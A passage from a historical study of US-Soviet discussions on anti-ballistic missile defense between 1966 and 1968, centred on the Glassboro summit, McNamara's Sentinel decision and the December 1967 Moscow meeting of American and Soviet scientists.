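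American analysts thought the system was weak. In May 1966 Spurgeon Keeny, of the National Security Council staff, wrote that a "very small number of missiles" with chaff and decoys could probably overwhelm it. It later emerged that the designers had planned for an attack by only six or seven ICBMs, when the United States had about a thousand. These assessments agreed, but they rested on intelligence and engineering because nobody ever attacked the system.

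A second Soviet network caused more argument. Americans called it the Tallinn system, after the Estonian capital, and expected it to have as many as 240 missiles by 1971. If it could stop ballistic missiles, the Soviet Union had begun building a national missile defense, but if it was meant for aircraft, the country had only a weak missile defense around one city. In December 1966 new intelligence showed that some Tallinn units had no link to the kind of radar needed to track missiles. This made an anti-aircraft role more likely, though the agencies still disagreed.

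The American military took these defenses seriously. By early 1968 the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the Air Force's nuclear missiles, had aimed more than 100 Minuteman missiles, over a tenth of the American ICBM force, at Soviet defensive sites. Some of these targets were Tallinn sites and early-warning radars, but most may have been around Moscow. The planners knew about chaff and decoys but apparently did not trust them enough to aim the missiles elsewhere. The American scientists had told Soviet colleagues in 1964 to expect such a reaction even to a weak defense. In a war, the Moscow radars would have left the people living near them worse off by drawing American missiles.

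### Scientists and generals in Washington

On January 4, 1967, Johnson met McNamara, the Joint Chiefs and a group of outside advisers. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) records three options: do nothing, build a "thin" defense for about $4.2 billion, or defend 25 cities for about $13 billion. McNamara expected the thin system to cost 25 to 50 percent more than the estimate, and the city defense to reach $40 billion over ten years.

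Wheeler again asked for the city defense, saying that one benefit would be showing that the United States was "not first-strike minded". Soviet planners who counted warheads as McNamara did would have concluded the opposite.

Five scientists then spoke, all opposed to defending the cities. Four had served in turn as the president's science adviser: James Killian, George Kistiakowsky, Jerome Wiesner and Donald Hornig, who still held the post. The fifth, Herbert York, had run research at the Pentagon. Kistiakowsky said that deterrence was designed to prevent a nuclear war, whereas building a defense meant preparing to fight one. York granted that a defense would save lives if the arms race ended there, but he expected the Soviet Union to respond, putting more American lives at risk each year.

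Wiesner, who had attended the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow, had spent much of his career on defensive systems, first against aircraft and then against missiles. He pointed out that when the Soviet Union built up its air defenses, the United States had enlarged its bomber force more than it needed to. In support, McNamara said he had found on taking office that 90 to 95 percent of American bombers could get through, although the Soviet Union had spent two and a half times as much on defense as the United States.

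The scientists' case rested on a prediction about Soviet behavior, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff disputed in a memorandum to McNamara early in 1967. They doubted that Soviet decisions about offensive missiles depended on the American defense as directly as civilian officials assumed. They did not object to exploring limits with Moscow, but they repeated their recommendation that the United States decide at once to begin deploying Nike-X.

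### The offer of talks and Kosygin's answer

Soviet officials set their terms for talks before Washington made a formal offer. On March 17, 1966, Dobrynin told Foster that any discussion of missile defense must include offensive missiles, according to a record published by the National Security Archive. On January 18, 1967, he gave Secretary of State Dean Rusk a message from Moscow that repeated this condition and also tied the subject to general and complete disarmament.

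Washington accepted the main condition nine days later. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history of the Johnson years, Llewellyn Thompson, the new American ambassador, handed Gromyko a personal letter from Johnson to Kosygin on January 27. Johnson warned that a Soviet defense would put him under pressure to build one too and to add offensive missiles. The Soviet Union would probably respond with a further buildup, he wrote, and neither country would be much safer. Thompson also delivered a formal statement that the talks could cover both offensive and defensive weapons.

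Kosygin answered publicly at a London news conference on February 9, saying that a defensive system "is not a cause of the arms race" but a factor that prevents the death of people. The agency's historian concluded that Kosygin did not appear to understand how missile defense could be destabilizing. Senior American officials explained the Soviet position in similar ways. In *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Katzenbach to the President's Special Assistant*, Katzenbach (1966) suggested that the Soviet habit of thinking in defensive terms gave some support to the view that Moscow was less rational about the problem. McNamara called the wish to protect Moscow "almost theological".

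The record of Kosygin's private talks in London makes this hard to believe. He discussed missile defense with Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, and George Brown, the foreign secretary, and a British diplomat let an American official take notes from the minutes. According to the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), Kosygin said he "fully understood" the view that one side's defenses stimulate the other to develop new offensive weapons. He rejected the conclusion, for three reasons:

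- If every country could perfect its defenses, nuclear war would be impossible and mankind could live in peace.
- If both countries gave up missile defense, they would spend the savings on offensive weapons.
- The right remedy was to abolish nuclear weapons, and McNamara's argument that offense was cheaper amounted to looking for the least expensive way to kill people.

The first reason depended on a perfect defense, which nobody knew how to build. The second was a serious point, and both countries kept adding warheads after they limited missile defense in 1972. It explains why Kosygin would not discuss defenses separately, though it does not show that they are harmless. The third was the moral position the Soviet government had held since the early 1960s. Kosygin also said that his government had made no final decision, that he did not want to develop missile defenses, and that they were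 very costly. Kohler, who had left Moscow for a senior post in Washington, sent the notes to the White House on March 1 as the best insight yet into how Soviet leaders saw the issue.

Gromyko gave Thompson a more pointed reply at the end of February. He accepted that there was a spiral but said American missiles had started it. In his account, one country piles up offensive weapons, the other has to strengthen its defenses, and the first then treats those defenses as a reason to build still more. He accused Washington of using "stability" as an excuse to preserve the existing balance.

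He had some grounds for this. On March 14 Adrian Fisher told a meeting of senior American officials that a freeze would leave the United States with a clear lead in ICBMs, though the Soviet Union would be ahead in medium-range missiles and missile defense. Wheeler wanted to maintain American superiority, while McNamara doubted that anyone could meaningfully define it. The country with more long-range missiles could more easily argue for mutual restraint, so a Soviet official could understand the argument and still be suspicious of it.

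The Americans could not agree among themselves on terms, but they proposed to Moscow that talks begin on April 12. Rusk told Thompson that even a short exchange about the Tallinn system might make an American defense unnecessary. Thompson gave the invitation to Gromyko on March 23 and got no reply.

### Glassboro

In June 1967 Kosygin came to New York for a United Nations session on the war between Israel and its Arab neighbors. He met Johnson on June 23 and 25 at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey. Benjamin Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* collects what each man said about missiles. On the first morning Johnson asked for talks on missile defense, and Kosygin answered that the root of the problem was the development of offensive weapons "beyond reason".

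At lunch Johnson had McNamara set out his case. McNamara described the action-reaction process and urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin asked what mankind would gain from banning missile defenses if other weapons remained free to grow. He said he would agree with McNamara if the Americans considered the entire arms race, offensive and defensive. McNamara replied that he was proposing exactly that. Kosygin went back to a recent speech in which McNamara had compared the costs of offense and defense, and he complained of its "commercial approach". That afternoon he told Johnson that he was still shocked by it.

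The sources give different dates for this lunch. A photo caption at the National Security Archive places McNamara's talk on June 25, but Read's extracts put it on June 23. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the second lunch includes no such presentation.

On June 25 Johnson asked twice when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives, but he did not get a date. Kosygin said the American proposals seemed to cover only defensive systems, and Johnson replied that they covered offensive systems too. Kosygin then offered to bring a delegation of experts from Moscow if Johnson really wanted to discuss disarmament, but he saw no real prospects while the Vietnam war continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

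At Glassboro, Kosygin was more likely unable to answer McNamara than unable to follow him. He arrived unprepared to discuss the subject and said he would have to consult Moscow. Treating the American offer as one-sided let him put off a decision that his colleagues had not made. Two accounts instead present a failure of communication. A study of the superpower summits, now at the Reagan Library, heads its Glassboro chapter "Talking Past One Another", and in the arms control agency's history Kosygin apparently could not follow McNamara's explanation. But he had told the British in February that he understood the technicalities, and Washington had accepted his condition in writing in January.

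McNamara's presentation did not go well either. In a letter to Rusk of August 4, published by the National Security Archive, Thompson reported that Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, thought it had been a mistake to have McNamara speak before so many people, which had inhibited him. Thompson added that the lunch had broken up before McNamara finished. Dobrynin had also heard McNamara's case in private and found it "much more convincing".

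### The thin system

Johnson had held back an American missile defense to give talks a chance. At Glassboro he told Kosygin that he was under pressure to spend about $40 billion on one. China had tested a thermonuclear weapon on June 17, and a congressional committee estimated that it could have ICBMs by the early 1970s. By August 2, less than six weeks after the summit, McNamara had drafted a speech announcing a thin defense against China, according to *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* (Rostow, 1967).

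The scientists had already answered the argument about China in January. Wiesner calculated that forty ten-megaton bombs, which 4 percent of the B-52 force could carry, would cause 150 to 200 million Chinese casualties, and concluded that ordinary deterrence was enough. Kistiakowsky said China could get around the interceptors with submarines or by exploding a dirty bomb 50 miles offshore. McNamara had called the case for the thin system "marginal" and warned it would be almost impossible to stop once begun, but he had also thought that building it might help push Moscow into negotiating. Hornig, too, would have supported a limited system if it helped to get an agreement.

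Foster's agency expected the deployment to set back efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and make the arms race harder to control. It asked the administration to tell the Soviet government privately that the system was aimed at China and would stay limited. Over the objections of the Joint Chiefs, the administration gave advance notice to its NATO allies, Japan, India and the Soviet Union.

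Officials also drafted terms to propose to Moscow. Each country would freeze its offensive launchers and could deploy up to 1,000 anti-missile launchers, five times the number that the 1972 treaty allowed. Washington never formally adopted this draft, so it still had no settled position on numbers when McNamara spoke on September 18.

In his speech, McNamara gave the fullest public statement of the case against missile defense and announced a decision to build a missile defense system. He also claimed that the United States had nuclear "superiority", a word the arms control agency had tried to have removed. Soviet officials who trusted McNamara could find in the speech a reason to negotiate, but those who did not could point out that the Americans had decided to build a system they were asking Moscow to give up.

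### Which Soviet leaders had heard the case

By then senior Soviet officials had heard the American argument several times, without any scientist's help. The table lists the main contacts.

| Date | Who heard it | From whom | What they heard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 16, 1964 | Dobrynin | Foster | Both countries could give up large defenses, which would cost at least $15 to 20 billion | Nazarkin |
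| January 27, 1967 | Gromyko, for Kosygin | Thompson, with Johnson's letter | Defenses on one side lead to more offense and defense on both | U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency |
| June 23, 1967 | Kosygin | McNamara | The action-reaction case, unfinished | Read |
| Before August 4, 1967 | Dobrynin | McNamara | The case in private | National Security Archive |
| September 1967 | Gromyko | Thompson | An advance copy of McNamara's speech | U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency |

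The January 1967 letter is the first of these contacts in which an American clearly set out the stability argument. Foster's 1964 proposal, as Dobrynin remembered it, was mainly about feasibility and cost. Soviet scientists had heard the stability argument at Udaipur three years before an American president put it to the Soviet premier. By March 1967 American officials knew that the Soviet government had heard the argument from the scientists. Cleveland told NATO that Soviet officials and scholars had met it at Pugwash and understood it well enough to publish rebuttals.

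Neither Brezhnev, who led the Party, nor any Soviet marshal appears in the table. Brezhnev presumably knew of Johnson's letter, but none of these records shows an American making the case to him or to the Soviet military in person. Dobrynin told Thompson that a diplomat could hardly hold his own in this debate, because opponents of an agreement could raise technical arguments that he was unable to dispute. Thompson took him to mean the armed forces, and gathered that the Soviet government had debated the matter at length. Soviet supporters of an agreement needed someone such as a Soviet physicist, who could answer the generals on radars and decoys in a way that a letter from Johnson could not. This is one reason to think that scientists mattered even if officials did much of the persuading.

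### Dissent in the Soviet Union

Andrei Sakharov, one of the chief designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the Party leadership on July 21, 1967, less than four weeks after Glassboro. He urged it to take up the American offer and agree that both countries would give up missile defense. He argued that a race in the new technology would otherwise make nuclear war more likely, and he asked permission to publish an article on the subject in a Soviet newspaper. The leadership refused and did not act on his advice.

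Sakharov's work was secret, and he did not travel to Pugwash conferences. After almost twenty years of designing weapons, he could judge for himself whether interceptors would work. His letter therefore suggests that the argument could convince a Soviet expert who had never discussed it with an American, but it is weak evidence that the scientists' meetings changed Soviet minds. It also shows how the official American offer helped Soviet skeptics of missile defense. In 1964 they could only have asked their government to show restraint and hope that Washington did the same, but Sakharov could ask it to accept a proposal that the American president had already made.

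In September, shortly before McNamara's speech, Pugwash met at Ronneby in Sweden, where a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military delegate reportedly disagreed over whether to limit missile defenses. In the 1950s the Academy had sent its delegates abroad with written directives, and a quarrel between two of them would then have been a serious lapse. If the report is right, either Moscow had not settled on a line or one of the two men was willing to depart from it. The disagreement fits what Dobrynin had told Thompson a month earlier about a long debate in which the military opposed an agreement. Neither account shows how strong each camp was. When Doty's group reached Moscow in December, the Soviet government had still not given Johnson a date for talks.

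## December 1967: three days of talks in Moscow

Millionshchikov had spent a year trying to get permission to invite Doty's group. On November 2, staff at the National Security Council (1967) circulated an unevaluated intelligence report describing his attempts. In late 1966 he thought he could arrange a meeting about missiles, but a general ban on such meetings stopped him, and he blamed the fighting in Vietnam. In June 1967 he said that the talks were urgent but could not yet go ahead. He tried again for September, straight after the Pugwash conference at Ronneby. Pavlichenko, who had accompanied Soviet delegates since 1957, told the Americans that approval had come "from the top", but it came too late for them to travel. In October Millionshchikov confirmed new dates, December 28 to 30.

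He also wanted secrecy. China had broken with the Soviet Union, and he feared that Chinese propaganda about a private meeting with Americans would undo any good that came of it. The Soviet press would report nothing, and Pugwash funds would pay for the meeting so that the Academy of Sciences could keep its distance. In a letter to McNamara that October, Doty (1967) wrote that he had heard that Kosygin had approved the idea and that official talks probably could not start before the American presidential election of November 1968.

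The staff member who circulated the intelligence report called the invitation a sign of interest but warned that it could be "a fishing expedition" ahead of official talks. The suspicion was reasonable, because if Moscow expected to negotiate, it would gain by first hearing from well-connected Americans what Washington might accept. But if Moscow wanted to know Washington's terms, it was probably at least considering negotiations, as American officials hoped.

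According to a short CIA comment that came with the report, Soviet scientists had on balance favored talks throughout 1967, and some had complained that their biggest obstacle was the Soviet military, which seemed to have an "inside track" to Kosygin's ear. The comment was preliminary and informal, and Soviet scientists had an obvious reason to blame the generals when they spoke to Americans. But the comment agrees with what Dobrynin had told Thompson that summer about opposition from the armed forces.

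### The briefing in Washington

On December 5 Doty's group met officials who dealt with Soviet affairs and arms control, including Herbert Scoville of the arms control agency, Morton Halperin of the Pentagon and Garthoff, then at the State Department. According to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), almost all the specialists on Soviet affairs thought the visit would be most useful if it brought the Soviet government to official talks. Washington had already proposed talks, but Moscow had not yet set a date.

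The officials also had questions they wanted the scientists to ask. They still did not know whether the Tallinn system was a missile defense. The Soviet Union had just paraded mobile ICBMs, which are harder to find and count than missiles in silos. It was also working on a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS), which would send a warhead partway around the earth in a low orbit. To the Americans, FOBS looked like a weapon for a surprise attack on airfields. Above all, the officials wanted to know how large a force the Soviet Union was trying to build.

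The officials also suggested that, if MIRV came up, the scientists could properly describe it as a response to uncertainty about the Moscow and Tallinn defenses, and so "effectively a penetration aid". The officials recognized that Soviet planners might find MIRV as destabilizing as Americans found the mobile missiles.

Afterward the group went to see Kohler. He thought Kosygin might understand the cost of the Soviet buildup but was not at all sure that the military or Brezhnev did. He advised the scientists to press for official talks, to have no formal link with the American embassy, and to stop using the word "freeze", which had taken on a bad connotation. They offered to carry American data on detecting nuclear tests to Moscow, but he thought this was a poor idea and wanted the first delivery to go through official channels.

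The scientists were therefore private citizens who knew exactly what their government hoped to hear. On the first morning, Doty told the Soviet participants that his group had good contacts in government and held views on the strategic balance close to the administration's, but that its members would speak as individuals and point out where they differed. This probably made them more useful to a Soviet government that was considering negotiations, because it could learn from them what Washington might accept without having to respond to an offer.

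On December 7 Doty (1967) sent Millionshchikov a statement of the group's concerns through the physicist Bernard Feld. Doty wrote that political and technological developments were driving both countries into a new round of the arms race, and that it seemed almost too late to prevent this. He proposed that they try to understand how each side saw the race, then look for points where both could accept stopping it.

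### At the table and in the back row

Ten Soviet and seven American participants met at the House of Scientists in Moscow on the morning of December 28. The main source for what they said is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, a confidential American record of about fifty pages. Benjamin Brown, the group's secretary, probably wrote it.

Besides Doty and Brown, the Americans were Wiesner, Ruina, Long, George Rathjens and Henry Kissinger. Rathjens directed the evaluation of weapons systems at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that worked for the Pentagon. Kissinger was a professor of government at Harvard and a consultant to the White House.

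Millionshchikov led the Soviet side and co-chaired the talks with Doty. His delegation included Artsimovich; Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the country's best-known physicists; Anatoly Blagonravov, an aerospace engineer; Vladimir Khvostov, a historian who had advised the Foreign Ministry; and Georgy Arbatov, who directed the Academy's institute for the study of the United States.

Alexander Shchukin spoke most often about the military logic of missile defense. The American note-taker misspelled his name throughout, and a correction at the front of the record identifies him as an academician from an institute in Leningrad. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists him as a lieutenant general in the engineering services and deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons development.

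Another nine people came for some or all of the sessions, sat at the back of the room and said nothing. They included Colonel General Anatoly Gryzlov, who was responsible for arms control at the General Staff; V. M. Karetnikov, another deputy chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission; and Stepan Korneev of the Academy, who was a KGB colonel. The National Security Archive also identifies the Sokolov on the American list as Sergei Sokolov, the first deputy defense minister, but this is less certain because the list gives no first name and the surname is common.

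With Shchukin at the table and Gryzlov behind him, the meeting was closer to track one-and-a-half than to track two. Soviet officers heard the American case in person, which no earlier American record shows them doing. Their presence also makes the Soviet statements harder to interpret, because a scientist who doubted missile defense would have had to say so in front of a general and a KGB officer.

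### Offense and defense together

Millionshchikov told the Americans that his side accepted their agenda, but the one he then read out was different. Its third item was ways of reducing missile defenses and "keeping them thin". This is the clearest sign in the whole record that the Soviet position was changing, because the Soviet side proposed discussing reductions before anyone at the talks had argued for them. In February, Kosygin had told reporters that missile defense did not cause the arms race.

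Doty set out the familiar American view that stability depended on a secure second strike for both sides. In the early 1960s the offense had seemed able to overcome any defense, but he feared that new technology would destroy this confidence within a decade. He listed five causes: the Soviet buildup, MIRV, the Chinese nuclear force, better missile defense, and a change in the relative cost of offense and defense. He said that together these would speed up the process of action and reaction.

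Doty said both countries were evidently going to have light missile defense systems, which would not be dangerous as long as they stayed thin, and he did not ask for a ban. Ruina said the planned American system was aimed mainly at China, but he admitted that Soviet missile defense had also had a lot to do with the decision. Americans who opposed building a system, he said, could hardly argue that the United States should hold back while the Soviet Union went ahead.

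Ruina then described MIRV much as the officials had suggested, as a penetration aid that Soviet missile defense had encouraged. But he added that missiles with several warheads could do more damage than those with one, and that the other side might therefore see them as a first-strike force. The officials had raised this danger in private. Conceding to a Soviet audience that the United States was also making the balance less stable made his account more believable.

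Shchukin asked whether the Americans meant that missile defense had triggered MIRV, and said that if so, he disagreed. Rathjens said yes, explaining that the new Poseidon submarine missile and the ICBMs with multiple warheads were in fact the American response to missile defense, though perhaps an overreaction. He said he had heard that the Soviet mobile ICBM was a reaction to the American defense and asked whether this was true. The note-taker recorded no reply.

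The National Academies agree with Rathjens that the Moscow defense did much to bring about MIRV. But both countries kept adding warheads after the 1972 treaty limited missile defense, which suggests that MIRV was not only a response to such defenses. Shchukin was right to doubt that these limits would be enough to stop the buildup.

Wiesner's idea of a minimum deterrent was 100 to 200 rockets on each side. He said the idea was close to the Soviet government's proposal at Geneva that each side keep a "minimum umbrella" of missiles while it disarmed. Wiesner's figure would have meant cutting more than nine-tenths of the American force, which Doty put at about 2,200 delivery vehicles. Wiesner argued that at this level each side could misjudge the other's numbers by a wide margin and still be confident that it could retaliate.

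But he thought that missile defense would be "unsettling in the extreme" at such low numbers. Suppose a defense can stop 50 warheads. It would make little difference against 2,200 delivery vehicles, but if a country had only 100 rockets and a first strike destroyed half of them, the defense could stop all the rest. The umbrella the Soviet side wanted was therefore incompatible with even a modest missile defense. Wiesner accepted that a defense would become useful again if both countries scrapped all their missiles.

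Shchukin objected to this last point, saying it was an illusion to think that countries could abolish offensive weapons and keep defensive ones, because they might use the defensive ones to attack. Two days later he argued that improving defenses was right at every level of armaments, which is hard to reconcile with this objection.

Kapitsa found a similar inconsistency on the American side. He said Americans had for years praised the Polaris submarine missile because an enemy could not destroy it in a first strike, and he asked why they objected to mobile ICBMs, which had the same advantage. Rathjens answered that submarines were large and that the other side could count them during construction. Wiesner said that if a factory turned out mobile missiles like sausages, nobody would know how many there were. Their answer was reasonable, but it shows that stability required missiles to be both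 hard to destroy and easy to count, and these requirements could conflict.

Khvostov thought the most important development was that the Americans were now talking about offense and defense together. He called this very different from what he had heard at Udaipur. Wiesner replied that in 1964 the Americans had only begun to assess the effects of missile defense. Millionshchikov agreed that there had been a "definite advance" and hoped it would lead to real progress.

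Before the first day ended, the group discussed the proposed treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The two governments still disagreed about whether the International Atomic Energy Agency or Euratom, Western Europe's nuclear body, should inspect West European countries. Artsimovich wanted the scientists to tell their governments to move ahead with the treaty. Kissinger said that countries without nuclear weapons resented being told to do without them while the United States and the Soviet Union were in a full arms race, so the treaty would not last unless the two also limited their arms. Over lunch, Khvostov told Kissinger he thought Moscow would be flexible.

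### A day on Vietnam

The group met at 5 p.m. on December 29 and discussed only Vietnam. Kapitsa had already called the war a great gulf between them, and Millionshchikov had said that he could not imagine an arms agreement while one side was risking a military confrontation. At this session, Millionshchikov said that he had not met a scientist in any country who thought the war morally or politically justified. The Soviet participants wanted the United States to stop bombing North Vietnam and withdraw.

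Kissinger gave most of the American answers. He said a poll had found 58 percent of Americans leaning toward doing whatever was necessary to win, and that the president felt more pressure from them than from critics of the war. He said the United States did not want to spend its resources on preventing a communist government in South Vietnam under all circumstances, but would not leave in a way that looked like a military defeat.

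The second day ended with nothing settled, and Kapitsa raised Vietnam again the next morning, comparing the American position to Napoleon's in Moscow in 1812. Kissinger then suggested how the bombing might end. A third party that both sides trusted could state its own understanding that negotiations would follow a halt and that the North would not send in more troops. Washington could tell that third party privately that the halt was unconditional. This would spare both governments a public concession. The Americans wanted the Soviet Union to mediate in this way, as Kosygin had between India and Pakistan at Tashkent in January 1966. Millionshchikov answered that Tashkent had worked because both sides showed good will, and that no mediator could succeed until Washington showed it too.

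Kissinger had said the day before that when a president received conflicting recommendations, an outsider the government took seriously could sometimes influence the choice. He was talking about Vietnam, but Doty's group hoped to have this effect on arms control. When the talks returned to missiles, the geochemist Alexander Vinogradov was less hopeful. He recalled that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal, including those for a complete test ban and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

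### How thin is thin?

On December 30 the group returned to missiles. Blagonravov said everyone would welcome a screen in the atmosphere that could stop every missile, but no defense was fully effective, so they had to consider how partial defenses affected the offense. He thought engineers would keep improving the range, accuracy, destructive power and reliability of missiles whatever the other side did about defense. But he conceded that defense could affect how many missiles a country built.

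This concession was important because the American argument centered on the number of missiles. Shchukin repeated at length that defense was always right and perfectly moral, but then said, like Blagonravov, that numbers were "another matter". Both men knew the technology well, and they now accepted part of the arms-race argument but not its conclusion that missile defense was harmful.

Wiesner had written a memorandum for the meeting, and the Soviet participants had read it in Russian. It listed four possible courses:

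- let both sides build whatever they could afford;
- ban missile defenses and freeze offensive weapons;
- ban missile defenses and reduce offensive weapons;
- limit offensive weapons and allow limited defenses.

Khvostov preferred the fourth, and the two governments chose something like it in 1972. American officials had already drafted terms earlier in 1967 that would have frozen offensive launchers and allowed limited defenses, so the scientists did not invent this combination. The talks may have helped the Soviet side get used to it.

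Millionshchikov then recalled hearing Ruina argue in 1964 for a ban on defensive systems. He said the Soviet side had opposed the idea and had not even thought it necessary to analyze it. Banning defenses without dealing with offensive weapons was something "we could not put to our own public, let alone to ourselves", he said, because memories of the Second World War were too vivid. He was very satisfied to see that his American colleagues had shifted.

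This is his own testimony on whether the Americans changed his mind in 1964. It confirms that the Soviet side rejected their argument at first. But he described the Americans as the ones who had changed position, and did not mention accepting their view later that year. With Gryzlov or his colleagues listening, he would have been unwise to admit this even if it was true. His statement is therefore weak evidence of whether he changed his mind, but it shows how a Soviet scientist could support talks without appearing to give in.

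He also admitted what stopped him from going further. If he recommended these ideas to a leader of his government, he said, the leader would examine him like a student, and he did not want to face questions he could not answer. Dobrynin had made a similar complaint that summer about diplomats who had to argue with the military. Soviet supporters of limits needed enough detail to defend them in Moscow.

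The participants could not agree on what a thin defense was. Doty wondered whether those who first developed missile defense had thought about its effect on a minimum deterrent. Artsimovich replied that the Soviet side did not distinguish between thin and thick defenses, and that perhaps those who had introduced the distinction should have thought more about it. Doty then read out the agenda item Millionshchikov had written, which used the word "thin". Artsimovich's reply is his only recorded remark on missile defense at the meeting. American accounts later credited him with helping to turn the Soviet government against missile defense, but the remark does not show that he already opposed it.

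Shchukin made the sharpest criticism of a thin missile defense. If it was so thin that it did not affect the balance between offense and defense, he said, it was a "cobweb" that would stop no attack. If it was meant for a third country such as China, the other superpower could never be sure of that. The second point applied to Sentinel. Some Soviet citizens had already told Americans privately that they thought the system might really be aimed at the Soviet Union.

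Doty thought the simplest solution might be to allow each side the same small number of interceptors and radars, too few to upset the balance. This would answer Shchukin's second point, because with so few interceptors it would not matter whom they were for. It would not answer his first, because neither side would gain much protection, and a government that wanted its defense to save lives would have little reason to accept such a limit. The 1972 treaty took the same approach, setting equal and very low limits on interceptors.

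Rathjens asked whether defenses for missile silos should count separately, since they could not protect cities. Doty called them a prime example of a defense that served a second strike, but Rathjens was not sure that anyone could tell them apart from defenses of a wider area. Shchukin suggested considering both. The participants did not resolve the question and put it on a list for later study.

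### The questions that went unanswered

The Americans had come with questions from their government as well as arguments. The record shows how little they learned.

| American question | Who asked | Soviet response in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Tallinn system meant for aircraft, missiles or both? | Rathjens | None |
| What is the orbital bombardment system for? | Rathjens | None |
| If American forces stayed at their present level, at what point would Soviet forces stop growing? | Doty | Millionshchikov spoke about trust and Soviet good will |
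| Do talks on strategic arms have to wait for the end of the Vietnam war? | Doty | A long pause, then Millionshchikov raised a different item |

Some of the Soviet participants may not have known the answers. Secrecy was strict, and Millionshchikov told Wiesner that "our information is also too thin". Shchukin and the officers in the back row probably did know, but they had no reason to give away military information at an academic meeting. Long warned that if Moscow did not explain its missile defense, American generals would find a very attentive audience for the argument that the United States should prepare for the worst.

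Some Soviet questions were equally hard for the Americans. Shchukin asked whether the limited American system would remain limited, and Long replied that, as an American citizen, he would like to know the same thing. Wiesner reminded the group that he and Ruina had advised their own government, as well as their Soviet friends, against missile defense. Their opposition helped show that they were not simply defending Washington's policy, but it also meant they could not promise that Washington would stop at a limited system.

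At the end, Doty and Millionshchikov revised the list of topics for further study into eleven questions. The first was whether the two sides could find limits on missile defense that both would accept. Another was whether both countries could agree to deploy only enough weapons for a second strike. Others included how to compare interceptors with offensive missiles, whether to treat the defense of cities and missile sites separately, what limits were possible without inspection inside either country, and what conditions had to be met before talks could start.

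The Soviet side had agreed only to study these questions. Even so, a vice president of the Soviet Academy had helped write the list, which treated the second strike as a possible basis for an agreement. His 1964 paper for the Study Group had been about general and complete disarmament.

The last session dealt with relations between the two countries, mostly trade. Artsimovich argued passionately that Soviet scientists needed American computers. Wiesner sympathized but pointed out that missile defenses depended on advanced computers, so selling such computers to the Soviet Union would help it build a missile defense.

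### Who had moved

In 1964 the Americans had asked for a ban on missile defense alone. They now accepted that any agreement had to cover offensive weapons too, and Wiesner said so openly in his memorandum. They had also stopped insisting on a complete ban on defenses, largely because their own government was about to build a missile defense system.

The Soviet participants treated American acceptance of the link between offense and defense as new, although Washington had accepted it in writing in January 1967 and McNamara had repeated it to Kosygin in June. They may not have been told about those exchanges, but more likely they knew of at least some of them and found it convenient to present the Americans as having changed their position. The Soviet government had always demanded the link, so its scientists could now say that the Americans had met its condition and that they themselves were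 free to discuss missile defense.

The Soviet position also shifted, though less. Millionshchikov had put the reduction of missile defenses on the agenda before the meeting, and during the talks two Soviet technical experts accepted that defenses could affect the number of offensive missiles. Nobody on the Soviet side agreed that missile defense was destabilizing, and Shchukin restated the moral case for it. None of them would say when official talks might begin.

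It is hard to credit the Study Group with this shift. The group had barely met for three years, and in that time Soviet officials had heard the same case from Johnson, McNamara and Thompson. The record shows what Soviet participants were prepared to say by December 1967, but not which of these contacts, if any, had persuaded them.

An American also wrote the record for American readers, relying on interpreters for at least some of the conversation, so it gives only one side's account. It includes almost nothing of what people said over coffee and meals. The two private remarks it does mention, Khvostov's to Kissinger and a Soviet participant's comment that neither country would bomb the other, were franker than most of what the Soviet side said during the sessions. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy, gave the group lunch on the last day, but the record includes nothing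 he said.

The most important missing evidence is what instructions the Soviet participants received beforehand and what Gryzlov, Shchukin and Millionshchikov reported afterward. If Gryzlov told the General Staff that the Americans had a serious argument, the meeting mattered more than the transcript suggests. If he reported only that they had revealed their plans for Sentinel and MIRV, it was closer to the attempt to gather intelligence that Washington had suspected.

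Doty pressed again for official talks, if possible while McNamara was still Secretary of Defense. Millionshchikov called the discussion useful but purely academic, and said his side was not ready to send the questions to the government. He promised further contact but could not say when the group would meet again.

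## 1968 to 1972: from agreement to talk to a signed treaty

On July 1, 1968, six months after Millionshchikov declined to say when official talks might begin, the United States and the Soviet Union announced that they would negotiate on strategic arms. They signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons the same day. Nazarkin sees the announcement as a kind of admission that the treaty's disarmament clause applied first to those two countries. He adds that American reasoning about missile defense reached Soviet leaders "in the long run" and led to a compromise, under which the talks would cover both defensive and offensive weapons. He does not name anyone who conveyed that reasoning to them.

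The invasion of Czechoslovakia and then a long review by the new Nixon administration delayed the opening of the talks until November 1969. On the day of Nixon's inauguration, according to Russian Life (2007), the Soviet Foreign Ministry repeated that it was willing to discuss limits. By then Americans were publicly debating their own missile defense, and that debate strongly influenced what Nixon could ask for.

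### The fight over Safeguard

In March 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published an article on anti-missile systems in *Scientific American*. Bethe had led the theoretical work on the first atomic bombs, and Garwin had helped to design the first hydrogen bomb. They argued that an attacker could get past Sentinel, the thin system McNamara had announced, with cheap measures such as decoys, chaff and high-altitude nuclear explosions that blind radars. Soviet physicists had heard much of this from Americans in 1964, and the article made it available to the public. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) notes that the article came out while the Strategic Air Command was planning attacks on Soviet defenses of the kind Bethe and Garwin thought easy to beat.

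*The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (von Hippel, 2025) describes a dispute over where to put missile interceptors as the turning point. The Army chose sites in the suburbs of big cities for interceptors with nuclear warheads of up to five megatons, about 300 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. In von Hippel's account, Congress started listening to the scientists only after residents objected.

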